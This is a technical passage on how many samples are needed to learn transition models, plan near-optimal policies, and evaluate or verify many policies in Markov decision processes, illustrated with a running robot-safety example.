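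A learner who knows the transition graph (which transitions are possible) can calculate an upper limit on the number of samples needed before collecting any data, and can skip every row with a single successor. Without the graph, the observed frequencies are just as accurate, since impossible successors never appear, but the learner can't be sure that the ten successors seen so far are the only ones. To address this, the learner can list the successors seen in a first batch of samples, then count how many samples in a second batch have a successor that isn't on the list. By the same reasoning as for failure-free runs, this count bounds the total probability of all unlisted successors.

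Knowing only that the rows have low entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next state is, helps much less. Han and colleagues show that the worst-case error of the frequencies then shrinks like 1/ln n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the error requires squaring n.

The number of samples needed also depends on the choice of confidence intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that many model-based tools used crude ones. In their experiments, better statistical methods cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

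### Learning from one long run

All these counts assume that the learner can query any pair at will, but someone who watches a single run of a Markov chain has to wait for each state to come up. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, work out how long the run has to be. Let π⋆ be the long-run share of time that the chain spends in its least visited state. That state needs about S/η² visits like any other, so the run needs on the order of

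S / (η² π⋆)

steps. They prove that this many are also necessary in the worst case, using chains with one state that is both hard to reach and hard to estimate.

If the chain visits all states equally often, π⋆ is 1/S and the run takes S²/η² steps, the same as querying every state. With a million states and η = 0.011, that is 8 × 10¹⁵ steps. If the chain instead visits its rarest state once in a billion steps, the run takes a thousand times as long.

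The observations in a run depend on one another, but the only difficulty this adds is that the number of successors observed from each state is random. If each state had an endless list of independently drawn successors, fixed in advance, and each step read the next entry from the current state's list, the resulting run would have exactly the same distribution as a run of the chain.

Slow mixing makes that number unpredictable. A chain mixes slowly if its starting state affects where it is likely to be for a long time. If a system has two halves and crosses between them about once in a trillion steps, a run of a billion steps will probably contain no data about one half. In Wolfer and Kontorovich's upper bound, mixing adds a second requirement of about t/π⋆ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, where t measures how long the chain takes to mix. This requirement is the larger of the two only if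 t exceeds S/η². In the million-state chain, t would have to be over eight billion steps, but for ten states and η = 0.1, a thousand steps are enough.

If errors in rare states count for less, those states no longer dominate the amount of data needed. *Learning Multiple Markov Chains via Adaptive Allocation* weights each row's error by how often the run visited that state, because no method can learn a row from almost no data. Wolfer and Kontorovich show that learning how often each transition occurs in the long run takes a run of length at most about S² times the mixing time, divided by η², whatever the value of π⋆. These measures are sensible for describing the chain as it runs now, but risky for judging a new controller, which may often visit states that the old one avoided.

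In a controlled system, the data also depend on which actions the controller tries. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao, 2024) studies logged data from controllers whose choices may depend on the whole past. If the influence of the past fades quickly, on the order of S²A samples are enough for a fixed accuracy. Under a weaker mixing condition, the paper's guarantee requires roughly S²A² samples, ten times as many in the running example. Both results require every state-action pair to keep recurring in the log.

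Without that requirement, even an endless log can contain too little data to learn every row of the transition model. In an example from *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025), a controller in one state picks a particular action with probability 1/(i + 1)² at step i. These probabilities add up to about 1.64, so the log contains fewer than two trials of the action on average, however long it runs. No estimator can reliably learn the row for that state and action. Controllers that gradually stop experimenting can produce logs like this.

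A learner who chooses the actions can steer towards rows that need more data, but getting there takes steps. For this setting, *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a method that takes about DΓSA/η² steps, plus terms that matter less when η is small. D is the average travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. The method of Gu and colleagues plans its route by rewarding visits to rows with a large c and few visits so far. Both methods need every state to remain reachable, so neither can learn about a corridor if the robot is stuck at the bottom of a stairwell.

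### What the expense buys

The simulation lemma applies to every policy and every reward between 0 and 1. With probability at least 95%, every row of the learned model is within η of the truth, and the values of all these policies, under all these rewards and from all starting states, are then within 0.5 of the truth simultaneously. In the running example, this covers 10^1,000,000 policies that assign one fixed action to each state. The guarantee also holds for policies and rewards chosen after looking at the data. The policy that is best in the learned model falls short of the true best by at most twice the error, which is 1 here.

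Direct simulation could evaluate about 140 billion policies with 8 × 10¹⁶ transitions, using fresh runs for each policy and keeping the same 95% confidence for all the answers together.

Anyone who needs an answer to every possible question cannot avoid the factor S². Suppose half of the states are permanent, like the dock, and every action in the other half leads to a random permanent state. If a learned row has L1 error η and the reward is 1 only in the permanent states whose probability the model overestimates, the computed value is too high by 0.9 × 10 × η/2 = 4.5η. Keeping this error below 0.5 for every row requires η to be at most 0.11, which takes on the order of 8 × 10¹⁴ samples. The estimate from the simulation lemma was a hundred times larger, so part of its dependence on the horizon may be avoidable.

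*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses systems of this kind to prove a lower bound. A learner that can only run the system from its start needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² runs of H steps to find near-optimal policies for every later reward. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that this rises to S²AH³/ε² if the transition probabilities may change from step to step. Existing methods achieve the higher bound up to logarithmic factors.

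These learners do not need every row to be accurate. Jin and colleagues set aside states that no policy is likely to reach. In the running example, if every policy reaches a state with probability at most one in a million, even a completely wrong row for that state can change a value from the start by at most 0.00001.

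## Why planning in an inaccurate learned model can still work

A learner who wants only one good controller can use a far less accurate transition table, even in rows that the controller uses constantly. The simplest approach is the plug-in method. The learner, who knows the rewards from the start, queries every state-action pair N times, treats the observed frequencies P̂ as the true probabilities, and gives this learned model to any planning algorithm. The planner returns the policy with the highest value in the learned model, and the learner uses that policy in the real system.

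Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved that this policy comes within ε of the best possible value in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the total number of samples is on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²).

This expression leaves out a constant and a logarithm. The proof holds for errors ε up to (1 − γ)^(−1/2), which is 3.2 in the running example.

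For the running example's target of ε = 0.5, the formula gives 4,000 samples per pair and 4 × 10¹⁰ in total. The table has about 10¹³ unknown probabilities, or about 250 per sample. If a pair has a million equally likely successors, 4,000 samples reveal fewer than half a percent of them. The learned row gives each of these about 250 times its true probability and gives the others zero. Its L1 error is about 1.99 out of a possible 2, while the simulation lemma requires 0.011.

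### Why the errors cancel

The Bellman equation uses only one number from each row, the average value of the next state. The learned model estimates this as the mean of V over the N sampled next states. Suppose half of the million successors have value 10 and the other half have value 0. The true average is 5, and the mean of 4,000 samples has a standard deviation of 5/√4,000, or about 0.08. So a row can give a good estimate of the average even when its individual probabilities are very inaccurate.

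As with counting failures, it makes no difference how many states could have produced each sampled number. For any value vector V chosen without looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality puts all SA averages within

t = 10 √(ln(2SA/δ) / (2N))

of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of pairs appears only inside the logarithm, which is about 20 for the running example.

Methods that first compute an interval for every transition probability lose this advantage, because they have to allow for the worst combination of errors within the intervals.

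The vector V* of best achievable values is unknown, but it depends only on the true system and not on the data, so the bound applies to it. Let e be the largest error in the learned model's best values, over all states and first actions. As in the simulation lemma, it consists of a one-step error, here at most γt, and the discounted error in later states, so e ≤ γt + γe and therefore

e ≤ γt / (1 − γ).

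With γ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.5 once N reaches about 321,000. That is 3.2 × 10¹² samples in total, with all constants and logarithms included, or about a third of the number of unknown probabilities. In general, the argument requires on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples.

An estimate of the highest achievable value is already useful for safety. If the reward is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, the policy with the highest value is the most dangerous one, so the estimate plus its error is an upper limit on the discounted failure probability under any controller.

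### A plan that depends on the data

Even when the best value is known, the planner's policy may not achieve it. The planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it may choose an action whose value it overestimates by e over a better one whose value it underestimates by e. This mistake loses up to 2e, and the policy can repeat it at every step, for a total loss of up to 2e/(1 − γ), or 20e in the running example. Limiting the loss to 0.5 then requires e = 0.025 and 400 times as many samples, about 1.3 × 10⁸ per pair.

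A better argument compares only two policies. Let π* be the best policy in the true system and π̂ the planner's choice. In the learned model, π̂ does at least as well as π*, since otherwise the planner would have chosen π*. Writing V̂ for values in the learned model, it follows that

V^π*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ [V^π*(s) − V̂^π*(s)] + [V̂^π̂(s) − V^π̂(s)].

The true loss is at most the error in the learned value of π* plus the error in the learned value of π̂. Concentration inequalities apply directly to the first error because π* does not depend on the data. The second error is harder to bound because the planner chose π̂ using the same samples that are used to estimate its value.

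A learned model's average of a value vector can be far from the true average if the vector is chosen after seeing the samples. In an extreme case, the vector is 10 at each of the 4,000 sampled successors of a state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. Its average is then 10 under the learned model but 0.04 under the true one. A planner isn't designed to produce such a vector, but it does favour actions whose samples happened to turn out well.

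The safest response is to require accurate averages for all value vectors at once. Even if each value can take only ten levels, there are 10^1,000,000 vectors for a million states. The logarithm of that number is 2.3 million, compared with about 20 for a single vector, so the factor S returns to the sample count. In 2013, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Bert Kappen used a more careful version of this approach and obtained the rate SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), but only for ε up to 1/√((1 − γ)S). In the running example that limit is about 0.003, where the formula already gives 10¹⁵ samples, a hundred times the number of unknown probabilities.

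### Replacing one state by a fixed payment

Agarwal and Kakade's group avoided this problem by looking at one state at a time. The samples drawn at a state s can affect the learned values of other states only by changing the learned value of s itself. The group therefore alters the learned model so that a run that reaches s stays there and receives a reward of (1 − γ)u per step. The discounted sum of these rewards is u, so this is equivalent to ending the run with a single reward of u.

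The best values in the altered model depend on u and on the samples from every state except s. For any fixed u, they are therefore independent of the samples from s, so a concentration inequality applies. If u equals the learned value of s, the altered model has the same best values as the original in every state, because the Bellman equations of the other states have not changed.

A vector with a million entries thus depends on the samples from s only through the single number u. Changing u by some amount changes no state's value by more than that amount, so the proof can cover the possible values of u with a grid, apply the inequality at each point, and allow for the distance to the nearest grid point. The simple argument for V* already shows that the learned value of s lies in a short interval around the true one, so 1/(1 − γ)² grid points are enough. In the running example, these 100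 points raise the logarithm from about 20 to about 25.

Statisticians call this a leave-one-out argument. The altered models exist only in the proof, and the learner never has to build them.

### How variance saves a power of the horizon

The argument for V* has a factor of (1 − γ)⁴ because it allows an error proportional to the full range of values at every step. Reducing this to (1 − γ)³ requires Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average mainly by the standard deviation σ(s, a) of the next state's value. The error in a policy's value is then roughly the discounted sum of σ along a run, divided by √N.

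In a single step, σ can be as large as half the range, but it cannot be that large at every step. A robot that falls down a stairwell loses all its future reward at once, and it can do so only once per run. To make this precise, let W(s, a) be the variance of the total discounted reward of a run that starts with action a in state s and then follows the policy π. It satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

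W(s, a) = γ² σ²(s, a) + γ² Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′, π(s′)).

The variance of the total discounted reward is the part that the next step resolves plus the part that remains afterwards. Repeating this split at every step shows that the one-step variances, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the total. The total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most 1/(4(1 − γ)²). Because the square root is concave, a bound on the sum of the variances also bounds the sum of the standard deviations. Agarwal and colleagues bound the sum of the standard deviations by √(2/(1 − γ)³), which for long horizons is far below the crude bound of 1/(2(1 − γ)²).

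With slightly sharper constants, the discounted sum of σ is at most 22 for γ = 0.9 and 705 for γ = 0.99, compared with crude bounds of 50 and 5,000. The number of samples grows with the square of this sum, so the sharper bounds reduce it by a factor of about 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99.

The equation for W describes one policy in one model, but the error bound combines probabilities from one model with values from the other. Agarwal and colleagues switch between the two models, which adds a term containing the unknown error itself. They can solve for the error only if N is at least on the order of 1/(1 − γ)², so their theorem covers ε only up to (1 − γ)^(−1/2).

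Chen and colleagues remove this condition for a fixed policy by treating σ as a new reward. The troublesome term is then the error in the value of that reward, so the same argument applies to it. Each repetition leaves a smaller remainder, which becomes negligible after about ln(1/(1 − γ)) rounds. Four rounds are enough for γ = 0.9.

### Why no method can do much better

Azar, Munos and Kappen also designed systems on which every method needs this many samples. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) uses a similar construction. Every state but one gives a reward of 1 per step. The remaining state gives no reward, and the system never leaves it. Each action keeps the system in its current state with probability q and otherwise moves it to the state with no reward. The value of always using such an action is 1 + γq + (γq)² + …, or 1/(1 − γq).

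With γ = 0.9, raising q from 0.9 to 0.918 raises an action's value from 5.26 to 5.76. Telling the two actions apart takes on the order of q(1 − q) divided by the square of the difference in q, here about 270 samples, times a factor for the required confidence. For general γ, the variance q(1 − q) is about 1 − γ and the difference in q is proportional to (1 − γ)²ε, so this ratio is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

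The better action is in only one state, and samples from other pairs don't reveal where it is. Each state also has a default action whose q is halfway between that of an ordinary action and that of the better one. A learner loses value if it tries an unproven action that turns out to be ordinary, or if it keeps to the default when the better action is available. To succeed wherever the better action is, the learner has to sample nearly all pairs this often, which takes on the order of SA ln(SA/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples in total.

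Zurek and Chen wrote a new proof because they found gaps in the one from 2013. The older proof assumes that an estimate for one pair uses only that pair's samples, but the pairs in its example share an unknown parameter, so samples from one pair also give information about others. The older proof also treats the errors for different pairs as independent, which can be false if the learner uses earlier results to choose where to sample next. The new proof covers learners that fix all sample sizes in advance. For learners that adapt, a 2020 result by Feng and colleagues gives the same rate, except that ln(1/δ) replaces ln(SA/δ).

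The lower bound applies to finding a policy that is nearly optimal from every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a 2002 method by Kearns and colleagues avoids the factor S when only a good action for the current state is needed. The method simulates a tree of possible futures from that state, and the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten actions, ten samples of each and a depth of ten steps, it has 10²⁰ branches, far more than the number of samples the plug-in method needs in the running example. The method makes sense for short horizons, or for systems with too many states to sample individually, such as Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷⁰.

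### From tiny errors to the full range

The rate for finding a policy has been the same since 2013. Later work extended the range of errors and sample sizes for which it holds. The following table compares the main results for the running example, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Method | Largest error covered | Fewest samples per pair covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013) | Plug-in | 1/√((1 − γ)S) = 0.003 | S/(1 − γ)² = 10⁸ |
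| Sidford and colleagues (2018) | Variance-reduced value iteration | 1 | 1/(1 − γ)³ = 1,000 |
| Agarwal and colleagues (2020) | Plug-in | 1/√(1 − γ) = 3.2 | 1/(1 − γ)² = 100 |
| Li, Wei and colleagues (2020) | Plug-in with slightly random rewards | 1/(1 − γ) = 10 | 1/(1 − γ) = 10 |
| Zurek and Chen (2024) | Plug-in | 1/(1 − γ) = 10 | 1/(1 − γ) = 10 |

Sidford and colleagues were the first to reach this rate with fewer samples than the table has entries. Their method estimates values directly without building a model, which made learning a model look inferior. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang showed that the weakness was in the earlier proofs, not in the plug-in method. According to Chen and colleagues, the standard versions of Q-learning, the best-known method without a model, fall short of the best rate in some cases. Learning the table therefore doesn't waste samples even for a single reward, although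 storing it takes more memory.

The sample-size condition in the 2020 theorem matters most for long horizons. With γ = 0.999, it excludes sample sizes below about a million per state-action pair. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) lowered this minimum to about a thousand. Nothing useful is possible with much fewer than 1/(1 − γ) samples per pair. In the hard example with γ = 0.9, the system drops out with probability 0.1 per step, so fewer than ten samples of an action often contain no dropout.

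Li and colleagues use a leave-one-out argument to make the policy independent of a pair's samples, as the earlier argument did for the values. The argument fails if two policies are tied in the learned model, because a tiny change in u can then switch the planner from one to the other. They break ties by adding a tiny random bonus to every reward before planning. In the running example, the bonus is, up to a constant, more than 10³⁵ times smaller than ε. Alternatively, in each state the planner can pick the lowest-numbered action whose learned value is within a tiny random margin of the best.

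Ties cause no trouble if there are exactly H steps and each step has its own transition probabilities. The planner works backwards from the last step, so its values for step h + 1 are independent of the samples for step h, and the plain plug-in method achieves the best rate for every ε up to H. The learner must sample each state-action pair separately for each step, so the total number of samples is on the order of SAH⁴/ε².

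Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, proved that the random bonus is unnecessary in the discounted case too. They also analysed the plug-in method for the long-run average reward per step, with no discounting. Earlier methods that achieved the best rate planned with a discount factor close to 1, and choosing that factor well required knowledge of the system that a learner may not have. A version of the plug-in method doesn't need this knowledge and takes on the order of SAD/ε² samples, where D is again the average travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect and the error ε is now on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is 10 and ε is 0.05, this is 4,000 samples per pair, as in the discounted example.

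That version perturbs the rewards and adds to every learned row a small probability of jumping to one fixed state, which keeps the learned model well connected. Zurek and Chen (2026) show that the plain method achieves the same rate. They also remove the last unnecessary logarithms by replacing the grid over u with two points. For each u, the proof measures how far u is from satisfying the Bellman equation at s when the values of all other states adjust to u. This discrepancy increases with u because no other state's value can change faster than u does. Two suitable values of u that do not depend on the samples from s then enclose the learned value of s, and the discrepancies at these two points bound the one in between.

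For a fixed discount factor, the improvement is small, since the grid added only about 5 to a logarithm of 20. But in the average-reward case, the proofs use discount factors that get closer to 1 as the amount of data grows, so a logarithm that grows with the horizon would also grow with the data. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the approach to controllers that must perform well even if the real transition probabilities differ somewhat from the sampled ones. The number of samples is still proportional to SA.

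### How much the constants matter

The figure of 4,000 samples per pair shows how the requirement scales, but a learner should not rely on it as a guarantee. The 2026 theorem states its constant, and with it the requirement becomes

N = 37² ln(16SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²).

For the running example this is 1.2 × 10⁸ samples per pair, 30,000 times as many. The elementary argument, in which the policy could repeat its mistake at every step, gives 1.3 × 10⁸, so the sophisticated proof barely improves on it at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, with the error still at 5% of the range, the sophisticated proof gives 1.2 × 10⁹ samples per pair, while the elementary argument gives 1.6 × 10¹².

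The true requirement is probably much lower. Keeping only the main term of Bernstein's inequality and allowing an error of 0.25 for each of the two policies gives roughly 300,000 samples per pair for γ = 0.9. This unproven estimate would put the total at 3 × 10¹² samples, again below the number of unknown probabilities. The upper and lower bounds in the 2026 paper have the same form, but their constants differ by a factor of about 100 million, so the theory alone cannot determine how many samples are needed.

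Planning in the learned model is comparatively easy. Each learned row has at most N nonzero entries, so with N = 4,000 the planner stores at most 4 × 10¹⁰ numbers instead of 10¹³. The planner also doesn't need to find the exact optimum, because the 2026 guarantee holds for every policy whose value in the learned model is within 1/((1 − γ)N) of the best, or 0.0025 here. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states, gets that close in about a hundred passes.

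### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds for one reward, chosen before the learner looks at the data. It does not make the learned model reliable for other purposes. For example, the learned row gives a probability of 1 that the next state is among the 4,000 successors already sampled, while the true probability is 0.004.

A different question can still be answered well if it was also fixed in advance. Li and colleagues proved that on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per state-action pair are enough to evaluate any policy that does not depend on the data. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) covers planning for m known rewards with the same data. The number of samples needed grows by a factor of about ln m, and never by a factor of more than about S.

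These results do not cover a common case in safety work, where an engineer plans for high reward and then uses the learned model to compute the resulting policy's failure probability. That computed probability has no guarantee, because the policy depends on the data and the planner's guarantee covers only the policy's reward.

Planning directly for a low failure probability provides a guarantee, but only to within ε. Suppose every action in every state leads to a fall with probability 1 in 100,000. With 4,000 samples per state-action pair, about 96% of the pairs have no recorded fall, so practically every state has an action that looks safe. The planner chooses these actions, and the failure probability in the learned model is zero. The true probability of a fall within 100 steps is about 0.001, which is well within an error of 0.05 but ten times too high for an owner who tolerates one failure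 in 10,000 runs.

Simulating the chosen policy reveals the problem, provided the runs come after the policy is fixed. A test that allows no failures needs about 30,000 runs to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and this policy would fall about 30 times in that many runs.

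## One policy, the best policy and every policy

That test needs only 30,000 runs because it concerns one policy and one starting state. Covering more starting states or more policies takes more data, even if the reward stays the same. The following table shows how the data requirement grows in the running example. It counts a run as 10 steps, the effective horizon, and omits constants and logarithms. With constants, the first row becomes the 738 runs calculated earlier, or about 7,400 transitions.

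| Question | Order of growth | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| What is one policy worth from one state? | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 4,000 |
| What is one policy worth from every state? | S/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Which policy is best? | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| What is every policy worth from every state? | S²A/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The second row has a factor of S because each state can have its own probability of leading to a fall, in which case data about other states don't help. It has no factor of A because actions the policy never takes are irrelevant. The factor of S disappears again if we only need the policy's average value over a known distribution of starting states, because we can then draw a new starting state for each run.

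### Every policy at once

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study the task in the last row, which they call uniform OPE (offline policy evaluation). For a set Π of policies, the estimates Q̂^π have to satisfy

|Q̂^π(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)| ≤ ε for all π in Π and all s and a

with high probability. Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward over H steps if the controller first takes action a in state s and then follows π. Because the inequality holds for all policies in Π at once, it also holds for a policy that somebody picks after looking at the data.

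Their data are n logged runs of H steps. Let d_m be the average share of the logged steps that the rarest state-action pair takes up. If Π contains all deterministic policies, some systems require on the order of

H²S / (d_m ε²)

runs. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that H³S/(d_m ε²) runs are enough, up to logarithms, when the transition probabilities may change from step to step. Until the lower bound, it was unclear whether the factor S was necessary.

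A generative model can sample all SA state-action pairs equally often, which corresponds to d_m = 1/(SA). The bound is then S²A/ε² for a fixed horizon. With the dependence on the horizon H included, it is H²S²A/ε² runs, or H³S²A/ε² transitions. The simulation lemma gives H⁴S²A/ε² transitions, so a better analysis could save at most one factor of H.

The proof is easiest to follow for two steps. Suppose the robot's first action sends it to one of a million rooms, and each room has one safe action and one that leads to a fall. A policy is then defined by the set B of rooms where it takes the dangerous action, and its failure probability is P(B), the probability that the robot lands in B. When P(B) is computed from a learned row, the largest error over all sets B is half the row's L1 error. Evaluating every policy to within ε therefore requires learning the row to within 2ε in L1, which takes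 on the order of S/ε² samples. With SA such rows, the total is on the order of S²A/ε².

For one policy chosen in advance, 738 samples of the row are enough for an error of 0.05. There are 2^1,000,000 policies, and dividing δ among them in Hoeffding's inequality raises the number of samples to about 139 million. In an earlier example, a reward chosen after seeing the data picked out the next states whose probabilities the model overestimated. Here the reward is fixed, but a policy can pick out the same states.

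Yin and Wang prove their lower bound only for model-based methods, which estimate a transition table and compute every value from it. In the two-step example, this restriction makes little difference. Suppose another method estimates P(B) to within ε for every set B. One can then find a row that agrees with all these estimates to within ε, since the true row does. Any such row gives a P(B) within 2ε of the true value for every B, so its L1 error is at most 4ε. The method must therefore have used enough data to learn the row. This argument explains the factor S²A for methods of any kind, but not the dependence on H.

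Evaluation becomes cheaper if only policies close to the planner's choice matter. Yin and Wang consider all policies whose learned values are within √(H/S) of the best learned values, in every state and at every step. Up to constants and logarithms, the plug-in estimates for all of these have an error of at most

√(H²/(n d_m)) + H^2.5 √S/(n d_m).

For small ε the first term dominates, and H²/(d_m ε²) runs are enough, which is S times fewer than for all policies. The guarantee also covers a planner that stops slightly short of the optimum, and its user can check the gap in the learned model. However, in the running example with H = 10, that gap can be at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 10. At ε = 0.5 the second term, which Yin and Wang could not remove, is still larger, so the saving is a factor of about 630 instead of a million.

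### What a safety claim asks for

The claim "no policy fails with probability above p" covers every policy but depends on only one number, the highest failure probability that any policy can produce. As noted earlier, this number is an optimal value with failure as the reward, so estimating it takes on the order of SA samples. Learning each policy's failure probability takes on the order of S²A. In the example with the rooms, anyone who knows what the actions do can see without sampling that the highest failure probability is 1 and the lowest is 0, but finding the failure probabilities of all the policies in between takes 139 million samples for just one row.

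The example also shows that the claim that is easier to certify, that a limit holds for every controller, is often false, because most machines can fail if the controller is bad enough. Such a limit is realistic mainly when designers have already removed the dangerous actions, for instance by limiting the robot's speed near stairs.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, estimate the maximum probability of ever reaching a given set of states. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for every state. It simulates runs with the actions that currently look best, updates the bounds after each run, and stops when the initial state's bounds are less than ε apart. An earlier method with such a guarantee would have taken longer than the age of the universe on a chain of 12 states, while theirs often gives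 fairly precise answers within minutes. Their algorithm computes its bounds from a separate interval for each transition probability, so it loses the cancellation of errors behind the SA rate.

An engineer may plan for high reward and then ask how often the resulting policy fails. Yin and Wang's lower sample requirement doesn't apply to this failure probability, because the policy is close to the optimum for reward but not for failure. The engineer could collect the larger sample needed for uniform evaluation, with failure as the reward. The maximum failure probability over all policies is also a valid upper limit, but it may be far too high. Usually the best option is to run the policy and measure how often it fails.

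### Many policies without counting states

Suppose a developer has a million candidate controllers for a system with two actions and wants to know, to within 0.05, how likely each is to fail within 10 steps. Dividing δ = 0.05 among the candidates raises the number of runs per controller from 738 to 3,501, so simulating each controller separately takes 35 billion transitions. Runs under one controller help little in evaluating another, because the two soon choose different actions.

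In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng reuse the same data across policies. They sample one next state for each action from the initial state, then do the same from each sampled state, and so on for H steps. Any deterministic policy follows a single path through the resulting tree, and this path has the same distribution as an ordinary run under that policy. One tree therefore provides one run of every such policy. Dividing δ among the policies is still valid even though their runs overlap. The developer needs 3,501 trees with 2,046 transitions each, or 7.2 million transitions, nearly 5,000 times fewer than before.

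The number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. For an infinite class, it grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of choices the policies can produce. If every policy compares a weighted sum of sensor readings with a threshold, the VC dimension is the number of adjustable parameters. The number of trees does not depend on the number of states, and the method works even if the controller observes only part of the state.

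The number of transitions per tree, however, grows like A^H. In the running example, the remaining rewards are worth less than half the permitted error after about 35 steps, so one tree would have about 10³⁵ nodes. A developer who searches the policies one at a time can save work by building only the branches the search reaches. If the simulator lets the user fix its random numbers in advance, no tree is needed and the exponential growth disappears. A list of H random numbers then determines one run of each policy, although the user still has to simulate each policy on each list.

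Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) also used a tree to choose a good action without restricting the policies. Their method is the tree search mentioned earlier, called sparse sampling in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. It samples C next states for each action instead of one, and repeats this from every sampled state down to depth H. It then works back from the leaves, averaging over the C samples for each action and taking the action with the highest average. C does not depend on S, because only the averages have to be accurate, as in the plug-in method.

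The tree has about (AC)^H nodes. With the theorem's values of C and H, a single decision in the running example would take more than 10^1,000 calls to the simulator, while the plug-in method finds a complete policy with about 4 × 10¹⁰ samples. Sampling less at greater depths reduces the number of calls to its square root, which is still far too many here. Merging nodes that have the same depth and state helps more, but the size of the tree then depends on the number of reachable states again.

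Kearns and colleagues show that some exponential growth in the number of calls is unavoidable. In a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one random leaf, any method needs on the order of 2^H calls to find the reward. The tree also has about 2^H states, so methods whose number of calls grows with S do no better on it.

### How much a set of policies can reach

If each of the million candidate controllers differs from the current one in a single state at a single time step, the full tree contains many branches that no candidate would take. In any one tree, the current controller follows one path of 10 steps, and a candidate can leave that path at only 10 places. Together, the candidates use at most 65 of the tree's 2,046 transitions, so about 230,000 transitions are enough to evaluate all of them.

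Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, turn this observation into a general measure, the spanning capacity of a class of policies. It is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in the class can together reach at a single step of any deterministic system. The definition uses deterministic systems because a sampled tree is one. For the controllers with one change, the spanning capacity is H + 1, regardless of the number of states. If controllers may differ in up to ℓ places, it grows like H^ℓ.

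Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let C(Π) be the spanning capacity of the policy class Π. With a generative model, finding a policy within ε of the best one in Π takes at least on the order of C(Π) ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, and H C(Π) ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² are enough. C(Π) is never larger than SA, A^H or the number of policies. In the worst case, choosing from a class therefore needs no more samples, up to factors of H and logarithms, than the most efficient of three simple approaches: learning about every state-action pair, trying random action sequences, or testing each policy separately.

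These bounds assume the learner can restart the system from states it has seen. Without restarts, a small spanning capacity is not enough. Jia and colleagues prove this with a system made of 2^(2H) combination locks. Each run starts in a random lock, and in some locks only a long sequence of correct actions improves the odds of a reward. A learner with restarts can keep trying the same lock, but one without them will almost never see the same lock twice.

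Controllers that differ from the current one by a single change remain easy to evaluate even without restarts. The developer can run the current controller unchanged in some runs and, in others, make the change at a chosen step, whatever state the system is in. These H + 1 kinds of runs provide data for all the modified controllers. Jia and colleagues extend the idea to classes in which every policy behaves like one of a few core policies except in a small set of states.

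Spanning capacity is a worst case over systems. Li proves that a learner with only a class of policies cannot always get by with fewer samples on an easier system. In one family of systems, a single data distribution covers the states and actions that all the policies visit, yet the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the horizon. Methods that also start with a set of candidate value functions, one of which is correct, can use this coverage to learn from fewer samples.

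### Sampling schedulers at random

Verification researchers often face systems with too many states for a table and no short list of controllers to test. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proposes picking schedulers (policies) at random and simulating each one. Storing a scheduler as a table would take too much memory, so the method represents it by a single integer. At each step, the simulator hashes this integer together with the states visited so far and uses the hash to select an action. The scheduler therefore makes the same choice whenever the same history occurs.

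The highest failure rate among the sampled schedulers estimates the maximum. The number of runs per scheduler needed to cover M schedulers at once grows only with ln M. In a model of a wireless network, 4,000 schedulers took 67,937 runs each for ε = δ = 0.01, or about 270 million in total. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, reduced the total to 1.2 million. They use a small part of the budget to judge how rare good schedulers are, then draw a suitable number of candidates. After that, they repeatedly discard the worse half and give the rest new runs.

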